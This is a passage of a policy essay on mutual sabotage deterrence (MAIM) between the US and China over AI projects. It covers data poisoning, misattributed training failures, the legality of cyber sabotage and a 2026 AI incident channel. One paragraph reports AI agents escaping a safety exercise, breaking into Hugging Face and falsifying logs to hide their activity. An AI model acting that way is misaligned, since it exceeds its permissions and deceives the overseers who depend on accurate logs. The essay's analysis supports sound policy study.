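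Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough harm to deter a rival. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, argue that a state that gives up a project is about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. If so, the state may as well pursue the project. Abecassis thinks sabotage would only cause delays, because developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. In tabletop exercises simulating a crisis, he has seen participants playing the United States and China sabotage each other, but he has never seen this halt AI development.

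A state could make its threat stronger by promising to punish the rival as well as disable the project. If the punishment costs P, the condition becomes

(1 − s) × G − s × P > C

If the punishment were as large as the prize, the rival would give up once it thought the chance of sabotage was above 45%, compared with 90% if there were no punishment. But Abecassis warns that threatening wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

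Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a rival completely. The rival might avoid the riskiest methods or spend time and money on defence. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that MAIM would produce a lasting stalemate, but a state would still have to decide whether a modest delay was worth the risk of retaliation.

### Mistaking an accident for sabotage

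Training runs sometimes fail without sabotage, which gives saboteurs some cover. It also means that a government can suspect sabotage when nothing of the kind happened. If q is the chance that a rival sabotaged a run, and a is the chance that a run disappoints by accident, the chance that a rival sabotaged a disappointing run is

q / (q + (1 − q) × a)

Suppose that sabotaged training runs always disappoint, and that one in ten other runs disappoints by accident. A government that believes its rival sabotages one run in fifty should put the chance of sabotage at 17% after a disappointing run. If it believes the rival sabotages one run in five, the chance rises to 71%, although the evidence from the run is the same.

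MAIM could make governments more likely to blame rivals for accidents because it would make every state's readiness to sabotage well known. Hendrycks and colleagues expect clear escalation ladders to reduce misunderstandings. A ladder could help a government interpret a known attack, for example by showing that the attacker does not intend a wider war, but it can't help the government determine whether a failed training run was an attack.

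A government that correctly suspects sabotage may still blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja call this objection misplaced because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. However, the victim decides whether to retaliate, and it may do so without being sure who was responsible.

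The attacker can also misread the situation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might mistake a rival's normal activity for a threat and sabotage it unnecessarily, or miss real progress until it is too late to act. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information increases the risk of conflict, but attribute this to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. The original MAIM paper suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

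Abecassis finds it circular to use threats to obtain inspections, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a developer could approach any limit in small steps. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with espionage and ambiguous limits, then clarifying those limits in talks. They point out that states deter attacks on power grids without defining exactly what would provoke a response.

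### Better defences and hidden projects

Cyberattacks often depend on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the program's maker. A victim that discovers an attack can close the flaw, and so can everyone else who uses the program. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have a limited supply of zero-days and may not want to waste them on less important targets. Poisoning public web pages doesn't require a zero-day, but a developer that discovers the poison can block its source and check older data.

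The victim might also change its approach to AI development. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States threatens massive retaliation, protects its data centres and conceals its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear limits and coordination. A government could also make up for much of the lost computing power by putting most of its country's chips into one protected project. Rivals would find such a project harder to observe, so they would be more likely to misjudge it.

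Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that strong physical protection is slow and expensive. They estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a project relying on one would cost several hundred billion dollars. In a later reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this spending leaves less for research, so even a threat of sabotage could slow a rival down. They also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles.

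Protecting against covert sabotage costs much less than building an underground data centre. Access controls, file hashes and reliable logs also protect against criminals and careless employees, so developers have good reasons to adopt them anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends better information security to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might still oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would leave rivals with fewer options short of physical attack. A company would find it hard to remain vulnerable to foreign intelligence agencies while keeping everyone else out.

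RAND researchers have proposed making AI projects more resilient instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that this could deter conflict without disrupting American progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. States have less reason to attempt sabotage if it would achieve little. But resilience without restraint could intensify the race, because a state that can withstand sabotage has less reason to limit its own AI development.

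### Could sabotage make a rival's AI more dangerous?

A state might keep using a damaged model because it has not noticed the damage or has nothing better. Conti expects some rivals to keep using partly compromised military systems. He counts their hesitation and mistakes as a benefit to the United States, but the same mistakes could kill civilians or start a fight that neither side wanted.

Sabotage could also affect safety indirectly. A developer that has lost months of work might shorten its safety tests to catch up. General sabotage might weaken a model's safety training as well as its abilities.

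Supporters of MAIM think it would make AI development safer overall. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to link their threats to particularly risky activities, such as fully automated AI research, so that rivals choose safer methods. This could work if the rival understood which activity had prompted the threat. After an unexplained failure, the rival would have no reason to change methods and might repeat the run in a hurry.

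### How likely are states to try it?

Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage by states unlikely while AI had little military importance and there was no urgent race to build it. States have sabotaged military technology, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure, as with Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become a similar target once it is central to weapons and as strategically important as infrastructure.

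VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes the two countries as racing to dominate the next generation of AI, so an urgent race may already be under way. But economic competition alone might not persuade a government to risk being caught interfering.

Delaney has put numbers on a broader forecast, in which China tries to stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeded. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives

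0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about a 25% chance that threats or attacks would slow AI development by six months or more.

These estimates are Delaney's personal judgements. He treats the steps as largely independent, even though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. The forecast also includes physical strikes, so covert sabotage alone is less likely to cause such a delay. But Delaney considers cyberattacks far more acceptable to governments than missile strikes, so a state is more likely to try them first.

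### What international law permits

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that international law has no general ban on sabotage in cyberspace, just as it has none on espionage. An operation's legality depends on its effects and purpose.

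The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other unless the target state consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state using force is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. They accept that some cyber sabotage could, and note that many people argue Stuxnet did, though no state has officially said so.

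An operation that doesn't amount to force can still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The rule covers only coercive interference in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen give more weight to the intended result than to the act of corrupting data. Poisoning meant to dictate China's choices might be coercive, while a carefully limited operation to slow its research might not be. They acknowledge that the rule is vague and that states have set few precedents for cyber operations.

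MAIM shows how hard this distinction would be to apply. A state that secretly makes a rival's model worse takes away some capability without demanding anything. But if it threatens further sabotage unless the rival abandons a project or admits inspectors, it is openly trying to dictate the rival's decisions. A deterrent threat may therefore be easier to challenge as unlawful intervention than a secret attack.

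Lawyers also disagree about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. The British government has argued since 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. France holds that such a rule exists, so an operation on its territory could be unlawful even without force or coercion. Corn and Jensen base their analysis on the rules about force and intervention, and data poisoning would face stricter limits under the French view.

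Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage of a bid for superintelligence as self-defence, and think such a bid could count as an act of war. Corn and Jensen reach nearly the opposite conclusion about AI development in general. They think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so it would not give the United States a right to use force in self-defence. The two pairs are discussing different projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to change as governments recognise the danger of superintelligence.

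Conti's argument mainly concerns American law. Under Title 50 of the US Code, the president must formally approve covert action and Congress must be notified. He thinks data poisoning could qualify as covert action, and recommends following the laws of war even in peacetime by choosing military targets and limiting harm to civilians. These steps would make an operation lawful within the United States, but the target country could still regard it as unlawful and respond.

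### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a direct channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

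Such a channel could help most with accidents that look like attacks. VOA gives the example of nearly 700 AI agents, built with OpenAI models, that broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If American agents did the same to a Chinese laboratory, investigators there might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick warning that the agents had escaped from a test would give China another explanation and help it contain them.

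Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

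A failed training run would probably not meet that threshold. Even if China used the channel to ask whether the United States had sabotaged one, a denial would prove little, because a covert saboteur would also deny it. Asking could also reveal that a Chinese project was in trouble. A government that admits to an accident is more believable, because it accepts responsibility for something its rival might not have traced to it.

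The negotiators also seem to have had other dangers in mind. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The White House did not specify in its announcement which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incidents would justify using it.

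On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. The two governments were still setting up the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Those methods could help each side recognise faults in its own models, but not determine whether a rival had caused them.
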